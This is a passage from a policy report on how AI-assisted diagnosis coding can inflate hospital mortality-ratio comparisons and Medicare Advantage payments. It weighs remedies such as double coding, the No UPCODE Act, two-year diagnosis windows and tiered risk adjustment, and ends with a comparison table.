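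### Reporting the ratio with coding held fixed

When a hospital introduces a coding tool, it could report its O/E ratio under both the old and the new coding. In the Minnesota documentation project, the hospital's ratio fell from 1.08 to 0.72, but it would have fallen only to about 0.94 if the expected death rate had stayed the same (2.12% ÷ 2.26%). The gap between 0.94 and 0.72 is the part of the improvement that depends on whether the added diagnoses reflect a real difference in patients' health or only fuller recording.

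That calculation assumes patients were equally sick before and after the project. A hospital could avoid this assumption by coding the same stays twice. Suppose coders who can't see the tool's suggestions review 500 stays, and their codes give 15 expected deaths. The tool's codes for the same stays give 18, or 20% more. If the hospital reports a ratio of 0.80, its ratio under the old coding would be about 0.96 (0.80 × 1.2).

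Double coding works less well if AI also drafted the notes, because the coders are then reading text the software wrote. The hospital could instead introduce the tool ward by ward in random order. If expected deaths rose only in wards with the tool, while patients' ages and test results stayed similar, the tool would be the likely cause.

Hospitals could reasonably object that their old coding was unfair. The Minnesota hospital probably had been missing real illness, so publishing only the ratio of 0.94 could preserve an error. But publishing only 0.72 could give it an advantage over hospitals that still miss the same conditions. Reporting both would show readers that the comparison is uncertain. A hospital already has most of the data it needs, so reporting both is one of the cheapest remedies, and companies that rank hospitals could require it.

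### Reducing the reward for extra codes

Congress and CMS can also change how much plans earn from coding without changing how diagnoses are coded. The U.S. Senate's *No UPCODE Act* (2025), sponsored by Republican Bill Cassidy and Democrat Jeff Merkley, would have Medicare calculate risk scores from two years of diagnoses instead of one, ignore every diagnosis collected through a chart review or health risk assessment, and fully correct for the remaining coding differences. PolicySoup's *S. 1105 (119th) Bill Overview* last listed the bill as still in the Finance Committee.

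Using two years of diagnoses would reduce the advantage of recording every chronic illness every year. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record an illness in 60% of the patients who have it each year, and a plan's doctors record it in 90%. The plan then has 50% more codes for equally sick patients. If each year's omissions are random, traditional Medicare would record the illness at least once in two years for 84% of these patients and the plan for 99%, so the plan's advantage would fall to 18%. But a false code that a plan submitted once could raise its payments for two years.

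Better Medicare Alliance, which represents the plans' side, objects in its *No UPCODE Act* (2025) that the change would delay recognition of new conditions. It would if CMS required a diagnosis in both years. If a diagnosis in either year counted, a new condition would enter the risk score as soon as it does now, though possibly with a smaller coefficient. The bill leaves this choice to the health department.

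Excluding whole sources of diagnoses would have a larger effect. The bill would exclude diagnoses from linked chart reviews as well as unlinked ones, closing a loophole in CMS's 2027 rule that four senators described in a letter from the Office of Sen. Merkley (2026). Diagnoses from visits would still count, so plans might respond by paying for more visits and more ambient scribes.

Better Medicare Alliance argues that the exclusion would make home assessments less common and hurt members who are homebound, poor, chronically ill or in rural areas. Plans would have less reason to pay for the assessments, although the bill wouldn't ban them. The concern is strongest for homebound people who rarely see a doctor, because a home visit may produce the only record of a real illness. CMS could count a diagnosis from a home visit once another clinician had confirmed it or treated the illness. This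 would fit the group's proposal for better follow-up care.

A larger across-the-board cut would save money but barely change the incentive to add codes. Raising the current 5.9% cut to 10%, for example, would reduce the value of Mr. Smith's obesity code from $1,968 to $1,883. It would also take money from plans that don't code intensively. Dai and colleagues worry that it would especially hurt medical practices serving poor patients, because they may adopt AI late.

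KFF describes a tiered adjustment, in which plans that coded more intensively in the past would take larger cuts to their risk scores. Suppose one plan codes its members exactly as traditional Medicare would, and another produces scores 20% higher for equally sick people. A uniform 10% cut leaves the first plan underpaid by 10% and the second overpaid by 8%. Cutting only the second plan's scores, by 16.7%, pays both correctly. A tiered adjustment would also make each extra code less valuable to a plan, because the code would increase its future cut.

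Intensive coding is hard to tell from illness. If the second plan's members really were 10% sicker, the same adjustment would underpay it by about 9%. Better Medicare Alliance makes this objection, warning of blunt cuts that ignore how sick patients are. The objection matters because, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes, risk adjustment exists so that plans aren't deterred from caring for sicker people. CMS could use independent examinations or test results to set the tiers more accurately. CMS has acknowledged that the present system may also be unfair, disadvantaging smaller and newer plans and encouraging investment in coding, according to Becker's *CMS pitches star ratings reform in 2027 Medicare Advantage rule*.

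### What the cuts would cost members

The $124 billion in ten-year savings often attributed to the No UPCODE Act comes from a Congressional Budget Office report on budget options, according to *Cassidy, Merkley Introduce Bill to Stop Overpayments in the Medicare Advantage Program* (Office of Sen. Merkley). The Office of Sen. Cassidy (2025) later put the bill's savings at $200 billion to $270 billion.

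*Estimated Impact to MA Plan Rebates and Payments* (Hammelman, Barkett and Kennedy, 2025), which Better Medicare Alliance commissioned, forecasts that payments to plans would fall by nearly $1.5 trillion through 2035. This isn't an estimate of savings, because the study also projects 6 million fewer people in private plans by 2035, and Medicare would still have to pay for their care. Of the $272.5 billion drop in that year, only about $105 billion comes from lower payments for the 41 million people who remain ($2,563 each).

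Hammelman and colleagues also forecast that rebates, the money plans use for extra benefits and lower costs, would fall by 43% in 2027 and 58% by 2035. Members would then need to pay about $2,663 a year to keep their current benefits. The predicted harm is larger because they assume that plans could make up only a quarter of the lost rebates by lowering their bids and couldn't recover any of the excluded diagnoses.

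KFF reports that in the first two years of the V28 payment model, insurers passed on only 17% to 24% of the expected payment reduction through lower benefits or higher costs for members. The No UPCODE Act would be a larger change, so members might bear more of it, but the V28 experience suggests that the study's forecast is too pessimistic. The insurers' group AHIP asked CMS to phase in its proposed 2027 risk-adjustment changes starting in 2028. Phasing in the No UPCODE Act would also give plans more time to adjust.

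AARP, which represents older Americans, and the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, support the bill. In July, House Democrats introduced a broader bill on overpayments to private plans, according to *Democrats Introduce Saving MEDICARE Act to Stop Insurers’ Profiteering Off Medicare* (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026).

### Payment remedies and hospital ratios

None of the bill's three changes would directly correct a hospital's O/E ratio, because mortality models could still count the excluded diagnoses. Lower payments might eventually reduce coding, but a hospital would still have a reason to record more illness if that improved its ranking.

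| Remedy | Hospital O/E ratios | Medicare Advantage payments |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and vital signs in the model | Protects against codes for conditions the tests measure | No effect unless CMS adds them to the payment model |
| Comparison with treatments and tests | Finds doubtful codes if someone checks hospital claims | Finds doubtful codes |
| Audio checks | Test only diagnoses from recorded visits | Test only diagnoses from recorded visits |
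| Labels and logs | Help auditors trace added codes | Help auditors trace added codes |
| Independent examination | Works poorly for patients who died | Finds false and missing diagnoses |
| Ratio with coding held fixed | Separates changes in coding from changes in outcomes | No direct effect |
| Two years of diagnoses | No direct effect | Narrows gaps in recording chronic illness |
| Excluding chart reviews and assessments | No direct effect | Removes the reward for codes from those sources |
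| Tiered adjustment | No direct effect | Reduces overpayment to plans that code intensively |
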